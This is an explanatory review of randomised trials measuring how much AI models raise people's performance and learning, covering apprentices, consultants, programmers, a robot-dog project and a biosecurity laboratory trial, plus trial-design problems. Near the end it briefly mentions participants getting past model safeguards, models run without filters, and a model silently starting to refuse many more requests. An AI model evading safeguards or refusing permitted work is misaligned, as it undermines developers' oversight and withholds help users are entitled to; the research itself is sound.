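Brosch and colleagues found that ChatGPT generally raised IT apprentices' scores more if they rated their own AI literacy above the median. The difference came mainly from their self-ratings on using AI effectively, rather than on understanding how the technology works. Their earlier schooling made no systematic difference. A lottery decided who got ChatGPT, so the gain in each half of the group is a fair estimate of its effect on those apprentices. But the apprentices who called themselves skilled with AI may also have been more motivated or better at IT, so comparing the halves doesn't show that teaching AI skills to the others would have helped them. Brosch and colleagues cite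 better evidence for that, a 2026 study by Mehmood and colleagues in which training in a particular AI tool increased both its use and its effect on productivity.

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan conclude that the decisive skill is "AI interaction competence", which they define as the ability to write precise prompts, check the answers and refine them. Participants with more of it gained more from ChatGPT, while those with little gained little or even lost. But the paper first says that participants rated their own competence in a survey, and later says that they did not and that the researchers inferred it from behaviour. Self-ratings could reflect confidence as much as skill. The study also measured the outcome with a later exam on what participants had learned, so the result may not apply to work done with a chatbot open.

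That study also randomly assigned three kinds of extra support among novices who used ChatGPT: a map of the main topics with a suggested order, a longer study day, or permission to study together. Novices with the map averaged 0.45 on the exam, compared with 0.38 for those with no extra support, and their scores varied less. Those who had to study four hours a day instead of three averaged 0.37. The map's benefit makes sense because beginners often don't know what to ask, and an extra hour of study doesn't solve that problem. However, the P value for the map's benefit was between 0.05 and 0.10, and the groups were small.

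The amount of AI use is an even less reliable guide to success. Among participants with AI in the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at cell culture. The odds ratio was 1.39, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a strong link remains possible. Some people also use a chatbot heavily because it is working well and others because they are stuck, and these two effects could cancel out.

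Participants who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture, and this association was almost as strong with AI (odds ratio 1.84) as without it (1.95). At least in this task, the models did not seem to make up for differences in general ability.

The largest dataset is observational. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool, Claude Code. Sessions by apparent novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate expertise or more. Most of the gain came from a working grasp of the subject, and deep expertise added little. Occupation mattered less. Software workers succeeded in 30% of sessions and everyone else in 26%.

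These figures have a circularity problem because Claude rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript. Claude repeatedly correcting the user was one sign of low expertise, so a session that goes badly for some other reason may contain more corrections and make the user look like a novice. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type and value, but that doesn't remove this problem.

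A trial could give everyone the same model and randomly choose who also gets an hour of training in what to tell it and how to check its replies. This would test whether the training improves people's results. The laboratory trial could not test this because everyone in it received the same training.

### The robot dog without its team

Robotics provides an extreme case of a model outscoring its users. In June 2026, Anthropic published a second phase of Project Fetch, in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, worked on the robot dog without a team. These are the results for the four tasks that both human teams had completed in August 2025, along with the amount of code that each wrote overall:

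| | Time for four tasks | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7's time is an average of three runs, which differed little on most tasks. The model quickly found a good way to connect to the robot's sensors, the problem that had delayed both teams, and much of its code worked on the first try.

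The model could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it still couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. People using the manufacturer's controller had managed this by watching the ball and correcting each push. A researcher with more robotics experience than the original volunteers also wrote a program that fetched the ball automatically, so a specialist still beat the model on the hardest task.

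The team had used an older model, Opus 4.1, which could not do the tasks alone and got stuck on connecting to the robot. Most of the 19-fold difference in speed could therefore come from the newer model, Opus 4.7, rather than from the absence of people. Anthropic would need to give Opus 4.7 to a new team of non-experts to find out whether people slow it down.

The working conditions differed too. A researcher plugged the laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, approved Claude's commands and told it when to move on. This may have spared Claude some of the work of connecting to the robot. Anthropic left out the tasks that required a physical controller and the time a person would have spent driving the robot with Claude's program. The teams also spent part of their day on discussion and side projects, which nobody had told them to avoid.

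### What uplift means when the person adds little

We can still measure uplift when the model does nearly all the work, but we learn little about the person from it. In the forecasting example, the office workers scored 41 alone and 58 with the chatbot, while the chatbot scored 66 by itself. The uplift is 17 points, but the workers' contribution is −8 because they scored 8 points lower with the chatbot than it did alone. If they had handed over the sales records and submitted the chatbot's reply unchanged, the uplift would have risen to 25 points and their contribution to zero. A larger uplift can therefore mean that people interfered less, rather than that they became more capable.

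Whether this matters depends on who is asking. A biosecurity analyst wants to know what an untrained person can achieve with a model, because the danger is the same whether or not the person understands the work. An employer who pays for both the worker and the model needs the comparison with the model alone, because it shows whether the worker improves the result. A worker who lowers the score may still be needed, since someone has to choose the task, supply the facts and take responsibility for the outcome. In a benchmark, the task and the facts are already provided.

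Model-alone scores may become a better guide to assisted performance on tasks where the model can collect the facts itself. A coding agent that reads a company's files doesn't need the user to describe them, which removes the step where *ChatBench* users lost most of the model's help. In medicine, often only the patient knows that a headache came on suddenly, so a better model will still have to get that fact from them.

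## Do people keep the ability when the assistant is taken away?

Almost every uplift figure so far was measured while people could use the AI model. To find out what they can do without it, researchers add a later test in which nobody may use AI.

Suppose the office workers return a week after the forecasting trial and forecast sales for a different shop chain, this time all without the chatbot. The control group averages 46, up from 41, because its members have done a forecast before. The workers who had the chatbot the first time average 41. The 5-point gap estimates how much using the chatbot earlier lowered people's scores when they later worked alone.

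The chatbot may have eroded people's skill, or the AI group may have lost nothing while the control group learned more. The second explanation is right if everyone could have scored 41 at the start. A test before the first task would distinguish these cases. Equal scores in the later test would also be ambiguous, because both groups might have learned a lot or nothing.

### Five questions for the consultants

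At BCG, consultants with ChatGPT outscored the control group by 17 to 49 points on data science tasks. Afterwards, both groups answered up to five short questions without ChatGPT. BCG (2024) explains that the questions covered all three tasks, although each consultant had done only two. The draft by Wiles and colleagues gives the effects and standard errors, which imply these 95% intervals:

| Question | Control group correct | Effect of having had ChatGPT | 95% interval |
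|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 35% | 0 points | −8 to +8 |
| Probability | 91% | +3 | −3 to +8 |
| Machine learning, first | 73% | +5 | 0 to +10 |
| Machine learning, second | 80% | 0 | −11 to +10 |
| Machine learning, third | 78% | −8 | −15 to 0 |

The average effect is almost exactly zero. Its margin of error is 3 to 7 points, depending on how strongly a person's answers to different questions are related. The test could therefore have missed an average gain of a few points, but probably not a gain of 10 points.

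The study could more easily have missed a gain among people who had practised a particular skill. For consultants who had done the coding task, the estimated effect on the coding question is again zero, but with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If one in ten of them had learned enough from ChatGPT to answer it, the study would have had only about an even chance of detecting the gain. On the probability question, 91% of the control group answered correctly, so there was little room for improvement.

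The control group also practised for up to three hours, using Google and Stack Overflow. The result therefore suggests that people learned no more with ChatGPT than with the web, though a five-question test is limited evidence. Nobody tested the consultants' knowledge beforehand, so we don't know how much either group learned.

Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a frame that strengthens the body only while it is worn. They write that once the technology is gone, "the enhanced capabilities disappear". That is probably true of most consultants who had never coded, but the trial didn't test it directly. A direct test would have required a second coding task without ChatGPT, since picking the right answers in a quiz is a different skill from writing a script that runs.

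### Programmers learning a new library

An Anthropic trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), tested learning more thoroughly. It gave 52 programmers 35 minutes to complete two tasks that required Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. One task was to write a timer that keeps printing the seconds while other parts of the program run. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. The AI group also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution on request.

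These people had programmed before but were new to one tool. All had used Python, the language of the tasks, at least weekly for over a year. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI. They had to find errors in code, explain what code does and answer questions about Trio's concepts. The AI group averaged 50% and the control group 67% (P = 0.01). The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, or 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 27 percentage points. It is fairly certain that using AI lowered scores, but not by how much. In a pilot with 20 people, the gap was 1.7 standard deviations, more than twice the 0.74 in the main trial.

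The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.39). The average probably understates the time saved, because four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time on the second task, while everyone in the AI group finished it.

The small gain in speed also depends on how the researchers set up the task. In the pilot, AI made people significantly faster, partly because some of the control group got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin then added syntax hints because they wanted to study how people learn Trio. A beginner would get stuck on syntax far more often, so AI would probably save them more time than it saved these programmers, though its effect on their learning is harder to guess.

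People in the control group also had to avoid AI, but 35% of them used it anyway in the first pilot, and about 25% did in the second despite explicit warnings. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Cheating is especially damaging in a study like this because the final quiz is meant to detect a lack of knowledge, which people can hide by consulting a chatbot.

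### Asking for explanations or for the answer

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used it | People | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
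| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The whole loss came from half of the AI group. The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the control group.

These results don't prove that asking for explanations protects learning. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. The 86% figure comes from two people. Anthropic therefore doesn't claim that the way people used the assistant caused the differences.

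A trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with high school students provides better evidence because it compared two versions of the assistant. Students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, but a tutoring version designed to support learning reduced the harm. This suggests that part of the loss comes from getting answers too easily, and that designing the assistant differently can prevent some of it.

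In the Trio study, participants may have learned by fixing their own errors. The typical control participant ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical AI participant. Some of the control group's extra errors came from misusing Trio, so fixing them meant learning how it works. The groups' quiz scores differed most on questions about finding errors and least on reading code, which both groups had done. Participants who typed out the assistant's code scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it, so the benefit probably comes from working out problems rather than from the extra time spent typing.

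### Ten minutes of fractions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, and the AI group had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. Participants could skip problems, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers. The second experiment was similar, and the third used reading comprehension. Each experiment took about 15 minutes.

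| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group and control | Skipped: AI group and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions, which also covered people who failed an attention check, removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. The second experiment used a test taken before anyone had AI, and it excluded similar shares of both groups. Its gap was 6 points, which is the more trustworthy figure for fractions.

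The evidence on persistence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the second experiment, chance could explain the difference in skipping (P = 0.24). The reading experiment found a clear difference, but with a much smaller sample. Skipping could also account for about half of the gap in solved problems in all three experiments, since skipped problems count as unsolved. So the AI group may have been less willing to try as well as less able to succeed. Participants gained nothing from a right answer, so some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the assistant. An employee with a deadline would have more reason to keep going.

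As in the Trio study, people who asked for answers did worst. In the second experiment they solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who asked for hints or clarification. People who had the assistant but reported never using it solved 89%, while the control group solved 77%. Neither of these last two groups got help from AI, so the gap between them must come from chance or from differences between the people. Such differences could also explain part of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints, even though those two groups had similar scores on the easy first test.

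We can learn only a little about technical work from these experiments. Most adults learned fractions and reading at school, so the participants were using old skills, whereas a non-expert writing a first program has no such skill to use. Technical projects also last longer than 15 minutes. In technical work too, people who receive an answer probably miss the practice of finding it. How much that harms them in data science or laboratory work is unknown, and Liu and colleagues caution against applying their findings to all tasks.

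### Why did the apprentices understand just as much?

The German IT apprentices, by contrast, showed no loss of understanding after using ChatGPT. Brosch and colleagues asked them four questions after each 20-minute task, and the AI group did better than the control group on several tasks. The result is stronger evidence because the study's plan in the AEA RCT Registry lists comprehension as a main outcome.

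The most likely explanation is the help available to the control group:

| Trial | Control group's help during the task | AI group in the later test |
|---|---|---|
| IT apprentices | No internet | No worse, and better on several tasks |
| BCG consultants | The web, with training in using it | About the same |
| Programmers learning Trio | The web and written instructions | 15 to 17 points lower |
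| Fractions, second experiment | The correct solution after each mistake | 6 points lower |

Struggling with a problem seems to teach people mainly when they have a reasonable chance of solving it. The programmers without AI could get themselves unstuck, and 22 of the 26 finished both tasks. An apprentice who doesn't know how to design a forecasting algorithm, and can't look it up, may learn little from spending 20 minutes on the question, while one with ChatGPT at least sees a worked answer.

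The tests may also explain part of the difference. Reading a good answer prepares people fairly well for questions about what a task involved, but less well for finding a bug. This fits the Trio quiz, where AI users fell furthest behind on finding errors. Greater experience is a less convincing explanation, because many of the programmers had coded for years, yet they learned less with AI and the apprentices did not.

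The four trials differ in too many ways to settle the question. A better test would randomly assign apprentices to use ChatGPT, a search engine or neither, and then have them find errors in a similar program without help. If the control group's lack of information explains the original result, the ChatGPT group should do better than the group with neither tool, but not better than the search engine group.

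### A week, three months and an outage

All of these tests took place within minutes of the task. People may forget what they remembered in the test by their next project, and a low score may only mean that someone was tired.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. They tested the students without AI straight afterwards and again a week later. Students who had used AI scored higher on the first test, and a smaller gain remained after a week. The gain lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them.

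Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. That may be why they learned more, while the programmers learned less. The students were tested on the topic, so they could use the time they saved on writing to study it. But writing and fixing code is a large part of what a programmer has to learn.

Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* (October 2026) describes a randomised trial with practising patent attorneys. After 90 days, senior lawyers who had used AI showed better judgment than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used AI showed no average gain, but more of them had high scores and more had low scores than juniors who hadn't. Even junior lawyers are trained professionals, so we can't tell from this trial how three months with AI would affect someone with no legal training.

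An outage is a natural test of retention because people lose the tool while doing their normal job. Brosch and colleagues cite a study of customer support agents who kept their productivity gains when their AI system was down. The agents had seen its suggestions in many similar conversations, so they may have learned phrases and solutions they could reuse. Someone who uses a chatbot for a single unfamiliar project gets much less repetition.

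### When does it matter?

The office workers' score with the chatbot matters most to a shop chain that needs one good forecast. An employer who wants those workers to become analysts should care more about the later test without the chatbot, in which they scored 5 points below the control group.

The risk of losing access is a weaker reason to worry about retention than it may seem. In the example, workers who rely on the chatbot score 58 with it and 41 without it, while those who practised alone score 46. The chatbot would have to be unavailable for about 70% of forecasts before the average for workers who rely on it fell below 46. But one day of poor performance can be disastrous even when the average is high, so a hospital or a power company might still require its staff to be able to work without AI.

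People can even work better after losing access, because the assistant may not have been helping them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of 36,000 users of the coding site GitHub around the time Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023. Less experienced programmers became faster and wrote better code after the ban, while experienced ones became slightly slower on routine tasks. The study involved an early version of ChatGPT, and users weren't randomly assigned to lose access, so the finding may not apply to current models.

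The need to check the model's work is a stronger reason to want people to learn. Junior programmers who review AI-written code need to find errors, and that is the skill on which the AI group in the Trio study fell furthest behind. If they have delegated every task to AI since they were hired, they may not know what a mistake looks like. Their company could give them some tasks without AI, or it could have an experienced programmer do the reviewing, though that works only as long as someone is still training experienced programmers.

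For a biosecurity analyst, whether users keep the ability matters mainly if the developer notices the misuse and closes the account. Someone who has learned the procedure could then carry on without the model, but someone who only followed instructions might get stuck at the next problem.

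## Can a trial stay valid while AI and its users keep changing?

Anyone in the control group of an AI trial can open a chatbot on their phone, whereas a company testing a new drug can keep it from the control group because nobody else sells it. A developer may also replace the chatbot halfway through the trial, and users keep getting better at using it, while a drug stays the same throughout.

Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers who had faced these problems. Three of the 16 studies discussed will probably stay unpublished, so the interviews cover some difficulties that papers leave out. But only 16 of the 53 people contacted took part, and just one worked for an AI company. The interviews identify problems that researchers face but don't measure how much each one distorts the results.

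### AI use in the control group

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, firewalls blocked the control group's access to AI for four hours a day. For the rest of the day, the researchers relied on a rule against using AI for help with the tasks. In a survey at the end, 65 of the 76 people in the control group said they had never used an AI tool during the study. Two said they had used one once, two said occasionally, and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four who reported using AI did not change any of the conclusions.

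This kind of contamination makes uplift look smaller than it is. If a share c of the control group gets the full benefit of AI, the trial measures only (1 − c) times the real effect. In cell culture, the AI group led by 13.6 points. If four of the 76 people in the control group got that benefit, the real gain would be 13.6 / (1 − 4/76), or 14.4 points. If the seven who gave no answer had used AI too, the gain would be 15.9 points. Contamination can't explain the trial's main result either, because it shrinks a gain but doesn't turn it into a loss.

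But people don't always admit to cheating. It was common in the pilots of the Trio trial, where participants worked online and could cheat more easily than in a supervised laboratory.

Some of the practitioners therefore recommend an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI without penalty, so that the researchers can exclude their data. The amnesty is a good idea, but excluding these participants would make the groups less comparable.

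Keeping everyone and adjusting the estimate is safer. In the forecasting example, that meant dividing the 17-point gap by 0.8, the share of the AI group who used the chatbot, which gives 21 points. If 20% of the control group had used it too, the researchers would divide by 0.8 − 0.2 instead, which gives 28 points. The result applies to workers who would use the chatbot only if assigned to the AI group.

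AI's advice can also reach the control group second-hand, for example when someone in the AI group tells them what a chatbot said. Keeping the groups in separate rooms reduces this risk, as does assigning AI to whole classes or teams instead of individuals, although the trial then needs many more people for the same precision.

### When the search engine contains AI

Even people who follow the rules may get help from AI, because Google now shows AI-written summaries above many of its search results. The firewalls in the laboratory trial blocked these summaries, but Zhang and colleagues relied on participants to switch them off, which works only if people remember. Some discussion sites have also added AI tools. Hong and colleagues let participants in both groups read Reddit but banned its AI tool, Reddit Answers.

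Blocking AI features in the control group's search makes the comparison clean, but it leaves that group with a kind of search people no longer get by default. This design suits a biosecurity analyst who wants to know how much AI in general has changed what a novice can do. An employer deciding whether to pay for a chatbot needs a control group with ordinary search, including AI summaries, because the staff already have those.

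If researchers compare each new tool only with current ones, they can miss a large change that happens in small steps. Suppose the office workers score 41 with an AI-free search engine, 50 with one that summarises its results, 58 with a chatbot and 65 with the next chatbot. Testing each tool against the one before gives gains of 9, 8 and 7 points. A regulator who acts only on gains above 10 would never act, although the total gain is 24. One of the practitioners called this a "boiling frog" problem. Keeping an AI-free group alongside a group with ordinary tools would solve it, as long as people are willing to join the AI-free group.

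### People who won't work without it

Finding people willing to work without AI is getting harder. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a new trial with 57 experienced software developers, who chose tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. More people than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks out of the trial. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

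If developers hold back a few tasks from a trial, the results can miss most of AI's benefit. A developer might have ten tasks. AI cuts eight of them from 4 hours each to 3.5, and the other two from 20 hours each to 2. Across all ten, AI reduces the total from 72 hours to 32, or by 56%. If the developer holds back the two long tasks, the trial measures a drop from 32 hours to 28, or only 12.5%.

Random assignment can't correct for the tasks developers hold back, because they do so before tasks are assigned. Some developers also left tasks unfinished after learning they couldn't use AI on them, and one finished none of those tasks. This makes the comparison less reliable even for the tasks in the trial. METR considers the data unreliable and is redesigning the study. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may explain some of the refusals.

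In most studies of non-experts, researchers set the tasks, so participants can't hold back the ones where AI would help most. But someone who relies on a chatbot every day may not volunteer for an eight-week trial with an even chance of having to work without it. A trial without such people will probably underestimate how much AI helps those who rely on it most. Paying participants more for a shorter trial, as METR has suggested, would attract some of them.

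### An older model as the control

A trial can give everyone an AI model and compare two models, so that nobody has to work without one. METR's pilot compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 in this way. Researchers can also hide which model each person has so that both groups expect the same amount of help, which is impossible when one group has no chatbot.

Researchers can estimate a new model's gain over unaided work by adding up the gains measured from one model to the next. If one trial finds that a chatbot adds 17 points to unaided work, and a later one finds that its successor adds 6 more, the total is 23. This total is less certain than either estimate. If each estimate has a standard error of 4 points, the total has a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points.

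The sum is valid only if the older chatbot still adds 17 points when the second trial takes place. It may add more by then, because people have learned to ask better questions. The tasks and the participants also have to be similar in both trials.

An employer that can't give a new tool to all its staff at once can use those still waiting as a control group, which is cheaper than setting one up separately. This works if something unrelated to the staff, such as server capacity, decides the order. If the people who ask first get the tool first, the comparison partly measures their enthusiasm. The control group also disappears once everyone has the tool, so the method can't show long-term effects.

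### When the model changes halfway

Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 on day 28 of their 39-day trial and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Everyone in the AI group got each model at the same time, so the comparison with the control group stayed fair. But the result reflects a mixture of models, mostly the older ones. Zhang and colleagues found that adding Claude Opus 4 halfway through their study had no significant effect on the results, which is unsurprising because few participants used it.

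Unannounced updates are harder to deal with. One practitioner preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had begun to refuse many more requests, although its name hadn't changed. The earlier version was no longer available. In a study where people start in different weeks, some participants could get a more helpful model than others without anyone noticing. The practitioners want developers to guarantee researchers a fixed, labelled version for the length of a study, but that version may be out of date by the time the results appear.

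Changes to a model's safeguards can matter as much as changes to its abilities. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards. Some may have had trouble without mentioning it, but the safeguards seem to have done little to reduce uplift in that study. A developer that later tightened them could reduce uplift for ordinary users without making the model less capable.

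### Knowing which group you are in

Participants in the laboratory trial regularly rated their own effort, which allows a rough check on whether going without AI discouraged the control group or made it try harder. The control group's average rating fell from 5.7 in the first week to 5.4 in the last, and the AI group's fell from 5.7 to 5.1. If the control group had been discouraged, its effort should have fallen further than the AI group's, but it fell less. The control group's slightly higher effort may have made AI's benefit look a little smaller than it was, but the 0.3-point difference is small compared with the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was about 2.

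A new tool can also make people work harder for a while because it is new. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that, in a short study, this effect can't be distinguished from a lasting benefit. The concern is smaller for the German IT apprentices, most of whom already used AI, and for the laboratory participants, who had eight weeks to get used to it.

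Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers don't always need to remove the effect of expectations. An employer benefits if staff try harder because they have a chatbot, as long as the extra effort lasts. But that effort is a source of error for a developer measuring the model's capability.

### Who leaves and who volunteers

In the laboratory trial, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions, 13 from the AI group and 12 from the control group. The similar numbers are reassuring, but different kinds of people may have left each group. Two of these people in each group still passed cell culture, and Hong and colleagues counted the other 21 as failures.

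Suppose that the ten people who dropped out of the control group would all have passed if they had stayed, and that none of the 11 who dropped out of the AI group would have. The 14-point gap in cell culture would then shrink to almost nothing. In the opposite case, it would grow to 28 points. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show that dropout can make a result uncertain even when it is balanced between groups. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends tracking dropout in each group during a study and setting a rule in advance for when to pause, so that researchers can fix the cause before they lose more people.

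Another problem is that volunteers may not represent the general population. The laboratory participants averaged about 115 on a reasoning test with a population average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. People with higher scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture, so a more typical group would probably have done worse. The trial's odds ratios suggest that participants scoring one standard deviation lower would have succeeded about 39% of the time without AI and 55% with it, a gap of 16 points. The trial's rates were 55% and 69%, a gap of 14 points. If that is right, the trial overstates how many ordinary people would succeed, but not how much AI helps them. But both odds ratios are uncertain, and most people who left early didn't take the reasoning test because it was given at the end of the study.

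Motivation is harder to adjust for. Nobody can recruit real attackers for a biosecurity trial, and a student paid by the hour has different reasons to persist. This is less of a problem in studies of work, where researchers can often recruit the people they want to learn about, as they did in the trials with apprentices and consultants. But one practitioner who studied legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

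Users' skill with AI also changes. A practitioner at an AI company suggested that a complete beginner might show little uplift today but succeed after six months of learning to use AI. The laboratory trial doesn't clearly support this. Participants with more previous chatbot experience did not gain more from chatbots in cell culture, and were estimated to gain slightly less. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage, and everyone had already taken a four-hour course.

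### What the guidelines would change

Most of the 33 recommendations in *Principles and Guidelines* come from long-established practice in medicine, psychology and economics. A few would change how readers interpret the studies above.

One approach is to state every result together with the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the comparison and the period. For example, among final-year IT apprentices in Germany, access to ChatGPT raised marks on advanced 20-minute tasks by 26 to 31 points, compared with having no internet. This claim is much narrower than "AI doubles what apprentices can do", and it makes clear that the comparison group had no search engine.

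Another is to report the average, the standard deviation and the number of people for each group. One extra line in the report of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 trial would have explained what the ± figures meant. Practitioners complained about missing details in developers' reports generally, and one said it was often impossible to tell whether participants had a day or a week.

The guidelines also warn that testing whether AI helps some users more than others takes about four times as many people as testing whether it helps on average. In the forecasting trial, the average effect had a standard error of 4 points. If half the workers in each group were experienced chatbot users, the standard error would be 5.7 points for the effect in each half and 8 points for the difference between the two effects. The results from the 673 apprentices therefore provide some evidence about who gains most, but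 the finding that previous experience made no clear difference is weak evidence because it comes from a trial of only 153 people.

*Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the framework improves research, and following all of it would be expensive. The paper argues against adopting only some of the recommendations, because a strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. That is true of a trial meant to settle a question, but a pilot that only looks for confusing instructions can safely skip many of the recommendations.

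### Four new models in one summer

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, describes the practical obstacles in an article for METR. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. AI companies launched four new leading models while it was running, and the results came out six months after the last session.

Righetti doesn't think developers can run such a trial for every model, and instead proposes large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check the faster benchmarks that developers use in between. If a benchmark score and the measured uplift rise together from one trial to the next, developers have some reason to trust the benchmark for the following six months. If the score rises while uplift stays flat, the benchmark is a poor guide to what people can do with AI.

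According to Righetti, the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run these trials, more than the cost. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to develop and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, so a trial is not unusually expensive by comparison. But this applies only to a trial the size of the laboratory trial. At that trial's average of about $12,400 per person, the 349 people per group needed to detect a doubling of the completion rate would cost nearly $9 million. The actual cost would be lower because most of the costs are fixed, but running such a trial twice a year would still be a major expense. Measuring an outcome that more people reach, such as cell culture, would be cheaper.

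Righetti also notes that adding another model costs little once a trial has its participants. That is true if everyone in the AI group can use all the models, as in 2025. To find out which model helps most, researchers would need a separate group for each.

The proposal works only if developers can respond to a bad result. If a trial in June shows that a model released in March is too helpful to would-be attackers, the developer can tighten the safeguards if the model runs on its own servers, but not once people have downloaded the model. Even when the developer can respond, the public is exposed to the risk for three months, which Righetti considers tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Righetti therefore urges companies to build and test safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed.

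A footnote in the article goes further and suggests a continuous trial that keeps recruiting participants and adds new models as they come out. As long as researchers compare people who joined at about the same time, the public's growing skill with AI would not favour either group.

### Errors in both directions

A trial may underestimate what people will eventually achieve with AI. It measures how well they use AI now, but a decision about releasing a model also depends on how well they will use it after a few years of practice, and one practitioner complained that people often confuse the two. Over those years, other companies may also build tools that make the same model easier to use. The laboratory participants had only four hours a day and could not study at home, so a determined person could put in far more time.

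The participants also had advantages that a novice at home would lack. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory with supplies ready to order, and they got DNA sequencing results back within a day. They never had to buy equipment or combine the separate tasks into one project.

These advantages helped both groups, so they don't necessarily exaggerate uplift. Suppose 10% of novices succeed in a prepared laboratory without AI and 20% with it, but only one novice in ten could set up the laboratory. The overall success rates would then be 1% and 2%. The gap falls from 10 percentage points to 1, but AI still doubles the chance of success. If AI also doubled the chance of setting up the laboratory, the overall rates would be 1% and 4%, a fourfold increase where the trial found a twofold one.

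The ban on asking other people for help probably had the opposite effect, increasing the chatbot's measured benefit, because outside a trial a beginner can also ask a friend or a forum. The ban is more realistic for someone planning an attack, who can't safely ask around. But that person would also need the chatbot to answer, and Hong and colleagues used models without the filters that might have stopped it.
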